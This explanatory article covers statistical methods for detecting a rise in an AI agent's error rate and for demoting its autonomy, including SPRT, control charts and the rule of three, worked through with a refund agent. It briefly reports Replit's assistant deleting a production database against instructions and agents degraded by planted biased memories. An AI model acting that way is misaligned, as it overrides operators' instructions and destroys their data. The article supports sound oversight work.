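# Detecting when an AI agent's error rate has risen: sequential tests, control charts and demotion rules

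## Error streams, autonomy levels and the two ways a monitor can be wrong

An AI agent that works without supervision makes some mistakes even when nothing is wrong with it. Error-rate monitoring means keeping a running record of the agent's successes and mistakes and using it to judge whether the agent has become less reliable. Factories have long used the same statistical tools to notice when a production line starts turning out more faulty parts. The tools also work for agents because mistakes such as botched refunds can be counted just as faulty parts can.

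The field has no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. An agent's mistakes can do more damage because it can act. In a sample of nearly a million tool uses by customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but payments belong to that small group. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial transactions as irreversible, along with deleting data and sending communications.

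As a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent to handle 100 refund requests a day. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, and pays or declines. When the agent is working properly, it gets 2% of requests wrong, about two a day. When something has gone wrong with it, it gets 6% wrong, about six a day. These figures make the rise serious, since errors triple, but hard to see in a single day.

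### Acting alone and acting with approval

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They sort agents into five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second, the user is a collaborator, who shares the work, and at the third, a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and expertise. At the fourth, the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea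 equipment remotely.

The refund agent moves between the top two levels. It pays refunds on its own when the shop's staff are observers, and waits for someone to approve each payment when they are approvers. Demotion is the move from paying alone to waiting for approval, and restoration is the move back. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Demotion depends on that separation, since the shop can quickly withdraw the agent's authority to pay alone without changing the model or its tools.

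*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, would make such moves routine. Agents with little established trust would work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, agents with a good record would work nearly alone, and a sudden drop in an agent's reputation score would cancel its permissions automatically. Current practice looks looser. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, acts only with its user's approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no approvals about 20% of the time, and over 40% of the time by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users), so they are still paying attention. But they grant autonomy on personal impression, and a shop with a payment system needs a rule it can write down.

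Having a person approve everything takes labour, and the approvals become less careful over time. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by a disengaged user. When 98 requests in 100 are fine, the reviewer soon gets used to clicking yes. A needless demotion therefore takes a few hours of staff time and also leaves reviewers less attentive when the agent really is failing.

### Turning work into an error stream

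An error stream is the time-ordered record of an agent's tasks, each marked as a success or an error. Before keeping one, the shop must decide what each entry represents.

The shop could record every step. If a refund takes five steps and any wrong step spoils it, a 2% error rate per refund corresponds to about 0.4% per step, provided the steps fail independently, which they generally don't. An agent that looks up the wrong order will also check the wrong policy and pay the wrong sum, so the stream shows three errors caused by one mistake. At the other extreme, the shop could mark each day as good or bad, but then it couldn't distinguish a day with five errors from a day with fifteen.

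Anthropic faced the same choice. For outside customers it could only study single tool calls, because it had no reliable way to join them into sessions. It could follow whole sessions only for Claude Code. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish outcome-level monitoring, which may only flag whether the task succeeded, from process-level monitoring, which follows the intermediate states and takes more resources. The natural statistical unit is one outcome flag per task. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) similarly assigns one score to each completed interaction and monitors the sequence of scores.

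A refund decision might count as an error if the agent paid the wrong sum, paid an ineligible claim or turned down a valid one. A five-euro mistake and a five-thousand-euro mistake then count the same, so a shop that cares about large sums should cap them separately. People or programs also have to label each decision, and both get some labels wrong.

The baseline rate, p0, is the agent's error rate while it works as well as it did when the shop granted it autonomy. The degraded rate, p1, is the higher rate that the shop tunes its monitor to catch. Here p0 is 2% and p1 is 6%. In practice p0 is an estimate, and often a rough one. If the shop checked 500 refunds before granting autonomy and found ten errors, the estimate is 2%, but the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. Some agents that later seem to get worse were never as good as the trial suggested.

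### How the rate can rise when nobody has retrained anything

The agent is more than its model, and most of its parts can change without the shop's doing.

The company that supplies the model may update it. Xie lists model updates among the causes of changed behaviour after deployment, and users and developers have recorded declines in deployed coding agents. The software around the model can also affect the error rate, as can whatever the agent has stored from earlier conversations. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested the effect of stored memories by planting them. With biased memories, the agents' use of tools degraded at rates between 38% and 83%, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. Planted memories are a harsh test, but the degradation occurred without any change to the model's weights. The error rate can also rise while the agent behaves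 as it always did, because a new product line or a holiday season brings requests of a kind the trial period never included.

Last, the outside tools an agent uses can change. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills (stored, reusable procedures), points out that a skill nobody has edited can fail when an outside interface or data format changes. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, measured a similar effect on 300 tasks in which a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to call the right tool with the right details. When they reworded tool descriptions, renamed fields and added one look-alike tool, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.3%. Nearly all of the loss came from the look-alike, which lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on its own, while renaming fields lowered it by 0.7. With GPT-4o-mini, on a different set of 200 tasks and with heavier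 changes, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 84.0%, a net loss of five tasks, which is too few to rule out chance.

These changes were designed for the study, though nine of eleven items checked in the Notion and Stripe changelogs resembled them. The loss on the small model is about as large as the four-point rise in the refund example, but the model started from a far worse baseline, so the result does not show that a good agent's errors would triple.

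Feng and colleagues propose certificates of autonomy that lapse when an agent's tools or surroundings change, until the developer has the agent evaluated again. This covers changes that somebody announces, but the shop may never hear that a supplier added a tool or that customers started asking for something new. In those cases it can rely only on the error stream, and *SoK* found that current systems mostly lack any means of detecting such drift early.

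### False alarms and late alarms

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the error rate has not risen. Detection delay is the number of tasks between the rise and the alarm. Suppose the shop counts the day's errors at the end of each day and raises an alarm if there are too many. In the fourteen invented days below, the agent works properly through day 10, and something breaks that night.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
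|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 tasks | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

With the limit at four errors, the shop catches the fault on day 11, the first bad day, but it has already demoted a sound agent on days 6 and 9. With the limit at five, there is one false alarm, on day 6, and the real alarm comes on day 12. With the limit at six, there are no false alarms, but the fault goes unnoticed until day 13, after 300 tasks. No limit both avoids false alarms and catches the fault on the first day, because days 9 and 11 have the same number of errors in the table, even though the agent was only unlucky on day 9 and was broken on day 11.

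Fourteen days are too few to judge these rules by, but their long-run averages follow from the binomial distribution if tasks fail independently. The mean time between false alarms (ARL0, for average run length) is the average number of tasks a sound agent completes before the monitor wrongly raises an alarm.

| Errors in a day that raise the alarm | Mean time between false alarms | Average detection delay |
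|---|---|---|
| 4 | 700 tasks (7 days) | 120 tasks |
| 5 | 2,000 tasks (20 days) | 140 tasks |
| 6 | 6,500 tasks (65 days) | 180 tasks |
| 7 | 25,000 tasks (246 days) | 250 tasks |
| 8 | 107,000 tasks (almost 3 years) | 400 tasks |

The two columns always move together, but at very different rates. Raising the threshold from five errors to seven prevents about 17 needless demotions a year. It also adds about 115 tasks of delay each time the agent really degrades, which at four extra errors per hundred tasks means about five more wrong refunds. Most shops would accept that trade, but it is a good one only because the rise is large. If the agent's error rate goes from 2% to 3%, the seven-error rule takes 32 days on average to detect the change.

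*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the same conflict in a simulated stream of measurements whose average shifts by a tenth of its normal scatter at observation 500. With the alarm threshold at 2, the monitor reacts 60 observations after the shift. With the threshold at 1, it would react sooner, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

More data eases the trade-off between false alarms and delay. A busier agent with the same error rates and 200 tasks a day could have a limit of ten errors, which gives a false alarm every 134 days and detects a real rise after 1.3 days. The five-error rule at the smaller shop gives 20 days and 1.4 days. Both figures improve only when measured in days. In tasks, the busier agent has about 27,000 between false alarms and a delay of 260, nearly the same as the seven-error row of the table. Cleverer rules can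 improve on the table somewhat, because a daily count ignores errors from earlier days. But any required level of false alarms sets a minimum delay.

The time to a false alarm can also vary widely around its average. Under the five-error rule, a sound agent has a 23% chance of a false alarm in its first five days. The term "mean time between false alarms" also assumes that monitoring restarts after each alarm and that any real change lies far in the future, as *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains. Some statisticians prefer to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this stricter guarantee often means a longer delay in detecting a real change.

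### A test that ends and a watch that does not

Before the shop lets the agent pay refunds alone, it collects evidence, decides whether the agent is good enough, and stops testing. Afterwards it keeps checking indefinitely whether the agent has become worse. Xie describes a related shift, from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?".

Confusing a one-time entrance exam with ongoing monitoring causes mistakes in both directions. Suppose the exam is one day's work of 100 tasks, and an agent fails if it makes five or more errors. A sound agent with a 2% error rate fails about 5% of the time, which is a conventional risk for an exam taken once. If the exam is repeated every day, the same agent will fail at least once within 20 days about two times in three. The opposite mistake is to keep one ever-longer average. After 100 sound days, the record holds 10,000 tasks and about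 200 errors. Ten degraded days then add 1,000 tasks and 60 errors, which raises the overall rate only from 2% to 2.4%, even though the error rate over those ten days was 6%.

After an alarm leads to a demotion, the operator must decide whether the agent is fit to work alone again. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) suits this decision because it adds up evidence task by task and stops once the total favours one of two fixed error rates strongly enough. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) suits monitoring an agent that already works alone. Its running total cannot fall below zero, so a long stretch of good work does not build up credit that would offset later errors.

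## What a single mistake shows

The SPRT and the CUSUM both add up evidence task by task. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence from each task, which is how many times more probable the result is at the degraded error rate than at the baseline rate. For the refund agent, an error has a likelihood ratio of 0.06/0.02 = 3. A success has a ratio of 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, so it is very weak evidence that the agent's error rate has not risen.

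If tasks fail independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. An error triples the combined ratio, and about 26 successes cancel it. One error in 50 tasks, the average for a sound agent, gives a combined ratio of about 0.4. Three errors in 50, the average for a degraded agent, give 3.8. The ratio tends to rise if the error rate is above about 3.7% and fall if it is below. Because the ratio compares only 2% with 6%, an agent whose error rate has risen from 2% to 3% looks more and more like a sound one as tasks accumulate.

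The factor of three is also imprecise, because the shop's trial only narrowed p0 to between about 1.1% and 3.6%. One error has a ratio of 5.5 if p0 is at the low end and 1.7 if it is at the high end.

### From evidence to a probability

To find the chance that the agent has degraded, the shop needs both the likelihood ratio and its estimate of that chance from before it looked at the record. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio to give the updated odds.

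Suppose the shop thought there was a 1% chance that the agent had degraded, or odds of 1 to 99. One error raises the odds to 3 to 99, a chance of about 3%. Two errors in ten tasks multiply the original odds by 3 × 3 × 0.96⁸, or about 6.4, which raises the chance to about 6%. The table also includes some longer records and a starting chance of 10%. It assumes that the agent was either sound or degraded for the whole record.

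| Record | Likelihood ratio | Chance of degradation, if 1% before | Chance of degradation, if 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error | 3 | 3% | 25% |
| Two errors in 10 tasks | 6.4 | 6% | 42% |
| Three errors in 50 tasks | 3.8 | 4% | 30% |
| Six errors in 100 tasks | 14.5 | 13% | 62% |
| Two errors in 100 tasks | 0.15 | 0.2% | 2% |

A degraded agent averages six errors in a day of 100 tasks. If a shop initially puts the chance that its agent is degraded at 1%, one day with six errors should still leave it thinking the agent is probably fine. A second such day raises the chance of degradation to 68%.

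The prior probability that the error rate has risen matters as much as the errors do. A prior of 10% might be reasonable just after the model's supplier announces a new version. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, more than two errors in a row would. An operator who reads suppliers' announcements can therefore act on a much shorter run of errors than one who doesn't.

### Why clusters mislead

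A sound agent makes three or more errors in 50 tasks about 8% of the time, even though it averages only one. The shop completes two 50-task windows a day, so the chance of at least one window with three or more errors is about 80% within ten days and over 99% within 30. Anyone who checks the latest 50 tasks after every task will see such a cluster sooner, after about 340 tasks on average, or three and a half days.

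People also tend to start counting when something goes wrong. After any error, a sound agent has about a 26% chance of making at least two more in the next 49 tasks, so a manager who opens the log because of one bad refund will often find a cluster even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

AI systems that supervise other AI systems may also react to clusters. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often agents in a team paid to check a teammate's work. Agents checked more after a single failure, trust came back more slowly than it had formed, and clustered failures did more lasting damage than the same number spread out. The order of the errors makes no difference in the table's arithmetic, but it matters if the agent could have broken partway through the record, because a cluster of errors at the end is then consistent with a recent fault. A monitor, like the CUSUM, has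 to give recent clusters some extra weight without treating each one as a fault.

### Demoting after any error

The simplest strict rule demotes the agent after any error. On average, it catches a degraded agent after 17 tasks, but it also demotes a sound one every 50 tasks, or twice a day. A sound agent has a 13% chance of getting through its first day without a demotion. If the chance of degradation was 1% before the error, there is a 97% chance that the demoted agent is sound.

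Zero tolerance demotes a degraded agent about 100 tasks sooner than the earlier rule of four errors in a day, which prevents about four wrong refunds each time. But it also causes 14 times as many needless demotions. That is a bad trade here because even a sound agent normally makes some errors. Zero tolerance would work well for an agent, or a kind of error, with a baseline rate close to zero.

### How much a clean record shows

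Some organizations also apply zero tolerance to promotion, and grant an agent autonomy after a run of tasks without an error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n error-free tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n error-free tasks rule out error rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

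*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and explains that drug regulators apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, use the same logic to test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. Each failed attempt adds −log(1 − p) to the evidence against a success rate of p. For a rate of 6%, each failure adds 0.062, and the total has to reach 3.

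Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculated how many clean approvals an agent needs before it may act alone. An agent needs 59 to rule out a failure rate of 5%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%. Ten clean approvals, which they describe as a common threshold, cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, so they are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. The chance that the next action fails is 1 in 12, not one in four, if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The paper comes from a company that sells such a permission system, though anyone can check this arithmetic.

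A clean run is a poor test for the refund agent. Ruling out the degraded error rate of 6% with 95% confidence takes 49 clean tasks in a row, and a sound agent, with an error rate of 2%, gets through its first 49 without an error only 37% of the time. If the count goes back to zero after each error and the agent may keep trying, a sound agent passes after 85 tasks on average and a degraded agent after about 330. The 95% confidence applies only to one run whose length the shop fixed in advance, and with unlimited attempts every agent eventually passes. Under the stricter standard of 149 clean tasks in a row, a sound agent needs 965 tasks on average to pass, almost ten days of the shop's refunds.

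Taneja and Weber also point out that an agent's actions on one resource resemble one another, so 149 clean runs carry less information than 149 independent ones. They add that the count covers only actions a person approved, so if the reviewer was stopping the bad ones, a clean run is partly evidence about the reviewer. Even a well-founded bound applies only to the failure rate per action. At a rate of 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions without approval has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure.

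Anyone reading a claim of zero failures therefore needs to know how many trials there were and what each one was. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on networks, plans a few hundred runs for each condition where the goal is to show that damage occurs less than 1% of the time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' reports of results at or near zero and found that OpenAI had counted repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic had counted many tasks with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly as n in the rule of three, and a 0% reported without a count might not mean exactly zero. For medical trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to the shop. If its checks catch only wrong sums,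 a clean record doesn't show whether the agent turned down valid claims.

### Errors that a sound agent almost never makes

One mistake can be enough to indicate that an agent has degraded, if degraded agents make that mistake far more often than sound ones. Suppose a sound agent sends a refund to another customer's account once in 100,000 tasks, and a degraded one does so once in 100. A single misdirected refund has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of degradation, which is stronger evidence than six ordinary errors in a row. If the chance of degradation was 1% beforehand, the mistake raises it to 91%.

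For this kind of error, demoting after one case works well. On average, it gives one false alarm every 100,000 tasks, almost three years of work, and catches a degraded agent after 100 tasks. Demoting after eight ordinary errors in a day gives false alarms about as often but takes 400 tasks to catch a degraded agent.

The result then depends on the two rates, and the shop can hardly measure the rate for a sound agent. By the rule of three, showing that a sound agent misdirects fewer than one refund in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tasks, which would take the shop more than eight years to collect. After 1,000 clean tasks, the shop can rule out only rates above 0.3%. If the true rate were that high, one misdirected refund would have a ratio of about 3, the same as any other error. So the shop has to get the figure elsewhere, perhaps from the pooled records of many shops or from knowing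 that the payment system blocks mismatched accounts unless something overrides it.

The second rate matters as much, because a mistake that a degraded agent is no more likely to make than a sound one has a ratio of 1, however rare it is. US rules for drug trials make the same distinction. eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the section of federal regulations on trials of investigational drugs, lets a single case count as evidence against a drug if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs. Events that patients often suffer anyway count only if an analysis of the whole trial shows that they are more frequent among patients taking the drug. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011) gives the example of a heart attack in an elderly patient, which does not count on its own, whereas one case of Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, does. The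 heart attack may well be deadlier, but it is much weaker evidence against the drug.

Even a telling case is only a reason to investigate. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment* says that one well-documented report can be a signal if the event is extremely rare without the drug, but that a single report rarely settles the cause. In the refund example, too, there is still a 9% chance that the agent is sound.

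The shop should list its telltale errors in advance, since almost any mistake looks unique when described in enough detail afterwards. No list will be complete. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a way to bound the chance that the next task produces a kind of failure not seen in testing. The bound has to come from the test data, because a system could always have a vast number of failure types, each too rare to have appeared. The bound helps in interpreting an unlisted error, because if a sound agent still produces a new kind of error every few hundred tasks, one more is weak evidence that something has broken.

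### Stopping because of the harm

A shop may also want to stop an agent after one mistake because that mistake did so much harm, even if the error rate hasn't risen. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as the product of three factors: the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. The error stream measures only the first factor.

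Suppose an ordinary wrong refund costs €40. At a 2% error rate, and with nobody checking, the shop loses €0.80 per task, or €80 a day. Suppose also that once in 100,000 tasks the agent refunds every order in the system, at a cost of €1 million. That adds an average of €10 per task, or €1,000 a day, even if the agent has not degraded. If degradation does not make this mistake more likely, the mistake is not evidence of degradation. It is still a good reason to take away the agent's authority to issue bulk refunds, which the shop should never have granted.

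Demotion changes the second factor in the formula. The agent fails as often as before, but a reviewer can stop the failure before any money moves. Without a reviewer, losses can build up faster than people can react. Srivastava and Sah give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a faulty algorithm.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how often agents break rules separately from how bad the violations are. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

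Taneja and Weber make this a rule. Of their 33 classes of action, 13 never earn autonomy, including destructive commands, access to credentials and changes to permissions. They reason that a clean record doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. An organization making its own list could start with the four criteria in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026): how widely the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had, and whether anyone could have noticed in time. These criteria are based on judgement rather than incident data.

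The drug-trial rules also keep the two reasons apart. Whether a single case counts against the drug depends on the evidence of a causal link. If a suspected reaction is unexpected and also fatal or life-threatening, the deadline for reporting it drops from 15 days to 7. The shop can likewise record the reason for each demotion, because the next step differs. When the evidence points to a higher error rate, someone has to find out what changed. After a stop for harm, there may be nothing to find, and the remedy is to cap payments or always require approval for that kind of action, even if the agent's later record is clean.

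## Sequential tests and control charts, step by step

Sums are easier to handle than products, so the usual monitoring methods add up the natural logarithm of each task's likelihood ratio. For the refund agent, an error scores ln 3, or +1.10, and a success scores ln(0.94/0.98), or −0.042. A total of zero means the record fits both error rates equally well.

### The sequential probability ratio test

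Abraham Wald published the SPRT in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). He had already described its properties in an April 1944 memorandum to a research group at Columbia University. The tester can choose an acceptable risk for each of the two possible mistakes, as Wald explained in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945).

Call the risk of failing a sound agent α and the risk of passing a degraded one β. The tester adds up the scores and checks the total after every task:

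- if the total is at or below ln(β/(1 − α)), the agent passes;
- if it is at or above ln((1 − β)/α), the agent fails;
- otherwise the test continues with another task.

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the two lines are at −2.25 and +2.89. In the invented run below, the agent makes errors on tasks 4, 7 and 10.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
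| Result | ok | ok | ok | error | ok | ok | error | ok | ok | error |
| Total | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 1.91 | 3.00 |

The third error takes the total over the upper line, so the agent fails after ten tasks. An agent that made no errors would pass after 55 tasks, and each error would delay the pass by about 27 tasks.

The likelihood ratio determines where the lines go. The upper line is at a ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18, so every record that ends there is at least 18 times as probable from a degraded agent as from a sound one. If degraded agents end there 90% of the time, sound agents can end there at most 5% of the time. By the same argument, the lower line limits the risk of passing a degraded agent to about 10%.

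The SPRT saves tasks because it stops as soon as the evidence is clear. A fixed-length test with the same two risks needs 194 refunds and fails an agent that makes eight or more errors. It would keep checking refunds even after an agent had made three errors in the first ten.

Wald's approximation estimates the average length of the test by dividing the average final total by the average change per task. A sound agent's total changes by 0.02 × 1.10 − 0.98 × 0.042 per task, or about −0.019. It ends at −2.25 in 95% of tests and at +2.89 in the other 5%, an average of −1.99, which gives 106 tasks. The same calculation for a degraded agent gives 89. The real averages are somewhat higher, about 110 and just over 100, because an error usually carries the total past the upper line instead of exactly onto it. This overshoot also means that only about 3.5% of sound agents fail, instead of 5%.

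These are averages, and a single test can run longer than 194 tasks. The test is slowest when the agent's error rate is about 3.7%, because the total then has no tendency to rise or fall. It takes about 165 tasks on average in that case. The risks hold only if the tester stops at one of the two lines. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that the SPRT needs a stopping rule fixed in advance, so it gives no guarantee to a manager who stops after 60 tasks and picks whichever line is closer.

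### The SPRT in tests of agents

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the SPRT for regression testing, rerunning an agent after a change to its prompt, tools or model to see whether it has become worse. Its worked example compares pass rates of 90% and 80%, with the same risks of 5% and 10%. A failed run scores ln 2, or +0.69, and a passed run scores ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12.

The paper says that the test takes 52 trials on average if the agent still passes 90% of the time and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. Wald's approximation gives about 54 in both cases. The figure of 34 can't be right, because no test with those two risks can average fewer than about 53 trials on the worse agent. (The paper's printed formula for the sound agent also has a sign error, which makes the number of trials negative.)

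The comparison with a fixed test has a similar problem. Bhardwaj gives 109 trials for the fixed test, but the formula cited for it is for comparing two samples and gives about 190. Testing one agent against two fixed rates takes about 100 trials by the usual approximation. So the SPRT saves about half the trials, whether or not the agent has become worse, and the paper's claimed 69% saving for a worse agent is too high.

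Bhardwaj also ran the method on real models, in scenarios covering online shopping, customer support and writing code. The fixed test used 100 trials each time and the SPRT stopped after 22, which the paper reports as a 78% reduction. But every run passed, and when an agent never fails, the SPRT's total falls by the same amount after each trial. The test therefore always stops at the same point, which is why the paper reports a spread of zero. The result measures only how quickly the SPRT clears an agent that never fails. An agent that passes 90% of its runs would need more than twice as many trials. The data contained no decline for the test to catch, and the paper leaves experiments with deliberately worsened agents for later.

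In the same experiment, Bhardwaj compared "fingerprints" of the agents' behaviour, such as which tools they used and how many steps they took, and reports detecting changes 86% of the time. Since the pass rate stayed at 100%, the agents had changed how they worked but not how often they succeeded. A shop might want to know about such changes, but they would be a poor reason for demotion on their own.

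*AgentAssay* also proposes a warm start, which starts the total at a value based on earlier test results instead of at zero. This is close to using prior odds, and it saves trials if the earlier results still apply. Results from a different version of the agent can mislead, and a misleading start could raise a 5% risk of error to as much as 37%, according to the paper's worst-case bound.

### Shewhart charts

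The SPRT ends once it reaches a decision, but a monitor for a working agent has to keep running. In Xie's general form, such a monitor computes a statistic from all the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time that statistic exceeds a threshold chosen to limit false alarms. The Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts differ mainly in the statistic they use.

The oldest is the Shewhart chart, named after Walter Shewhart, whose 1931 book set out the use of control charts in manufacturing. It asks whether the latest batch of work was unusually bad. For a proportion, the operator cuts the stream into batches of n tasks and raises an alarm if a batch's error rate is above

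p0 + 3 × √(p0(1 − p0)/n).

The square root is the standard deviation (sigma) of a sound batch's error rate, so this is called the three-sigma limit. For a day of 100 refunds, sigma is 1.4 percentage points and the limit is 6.2%, so seven or more errors trigger an alarm. This is the seven-error rule from the first section.

The last ten invented days in that section have error counts of 2, 5, 1, 2, 4, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 6. The agent breaks after the sixth of these days, and the chart signals an alarm on the ninth, when there are eight errors. The tenth day, with six errors, is back within the limit, although a broken agent averages six a day. A broken agent exceeds the limit on only about 39% of days.

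The chart handles small rises badly because it judges each batch alone. An agent that made six errors every day for a year would never raise an alarm. The chart also gives more false alarms when errors are rare. For measurements that follow a bell curve, a sound process exceeds an upper three-sigma limit about once in 741 batches. Error counts are whole numbers with a lopsided distribution, so the refund agent exceeds its limit once in 246 days even when its error rate hasn't risen. With batches of 50, it would do so once in 56 batches. The operator can't fine-tune the false alarm rate, because no count falls between six errors and seven.

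The chart performs worse when the baseline error rate is lower. If a sound agent made one error in 1,000 tasks, the chart would signal at two errors in a day of 100 tasks. It would give a false alarm about every 216 days and take 27 days on average to detect a tripling of the error rate. Any method would be slow, because rare errors provide little evidence per task, but Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues state in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* that this type of chart is not effective when the error rate is small.

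Waiting for the batch to finish also delays the alarm when the agent breaks badly. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated the delay for a process with a 1% baseline, batches of 100 and a limit of five errors. If the error rate jumps to 50%, the chart takes 56.5 items on average to raise an alarm. Raising the alarm as soon as the fifth error appears cuts the average to 9.5 items. They add that people rarely do this in practice, although it causes almost no extra false alarms.

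### Weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart estimates the recent error rate. S. W. Roberts proposed it in 1959 as a way to use older data without giving them the same weight as new data. After each task, the operator updates the average Z:

Z = λ × (1 for an error, 0 for a success) + (1 − λ) × previous Z.

The starting value is p0, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older results lose weight. After the chart has run for a while, its three-sigma limit is p0 + 3 × √(p0(1 − p0) × λ/(2 − λ)).

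For rare errors, λ has to be small. With λ = 0.1, the limit for the refund agent would be 11.6%, and a single error would take Z from 2% to 11.8%, so the chart would be a zero-tolerance rule. With λ = 0.01, a task loses half its weight after 69 more tasks, and the limit is 4.98%. In the ten tasks from the SPRT example, Z falls to 1.94% over the three successes, then rises to 2.92% with the first error, 3.83% with the second and 4.72% with the third, just below the limit. Another error soon afterwards would trigger an alarm.

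This chart's main attraction is that staff can read Z directly as an error rate, unlike a sum of logarithms. But its limit has the same flaw as Shewhart's. When errors are rare, "three sigma" doesn't correspond to a known false alarm rate, so someone has to work out that rate separately. A good record also delays the alarm. If Z starts at 2%, four errors in quick succession raise the alarm, but it takes six after a long clean stretch has brought Z close to zero. The delay is small because Z can't fall below zero, but it comes just when a previously excellent agent breaks.

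### CUSUM

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart in 1954. It asks whether the error rate has risen at some unknown moment, and it uses the same scores as the SPRT with one change:

S = max(0, previous S + score).

If a success would take the total below zero, the total stays at zero. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. In 1999, Reynolds and Stoumbos worked out this chart for a stream of individual successes and failures. They found that it detects changes substantially faster than a Shewhart chart on batches and also does better than a CUSUM that first groups the items into batches.

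The reset matters most when the agent has a good record. Suppose the refund agent completes 50 tasks without an error and then produces the same ten results as before.

| Task | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 57 | 58 | 59 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | ok | ok | ok | error | ok | ok | error | ok | ok | error |
| Plain total | −2.13 | −2.17 | −2.21 | −1.11 | −1.15 | −1.19 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.18 | 0.92 |
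| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 2.11 | 2.07 | 2.03 | 3.13 |

Most of the plain total's rise from the three errors only brings it back to zero. The 50 clean tasks don't affect the CUSUM, because they aren't evidence about whether the agent broke at task 54. The CUSUM always equals the plain total minus its lowest value so far, here 0.92 − (−2.21) = 3.13.

The gap grows with time. Over 30 sound days, the plain total falls to about −57 on average. If the agent then degrades, the total rises by about 2.7 a day, so it takes about three weeks to return to zero. The lifetime average error rate responds just as slowly. In practice, an SPRT would have passed the agent on about the second day and stopped checking.

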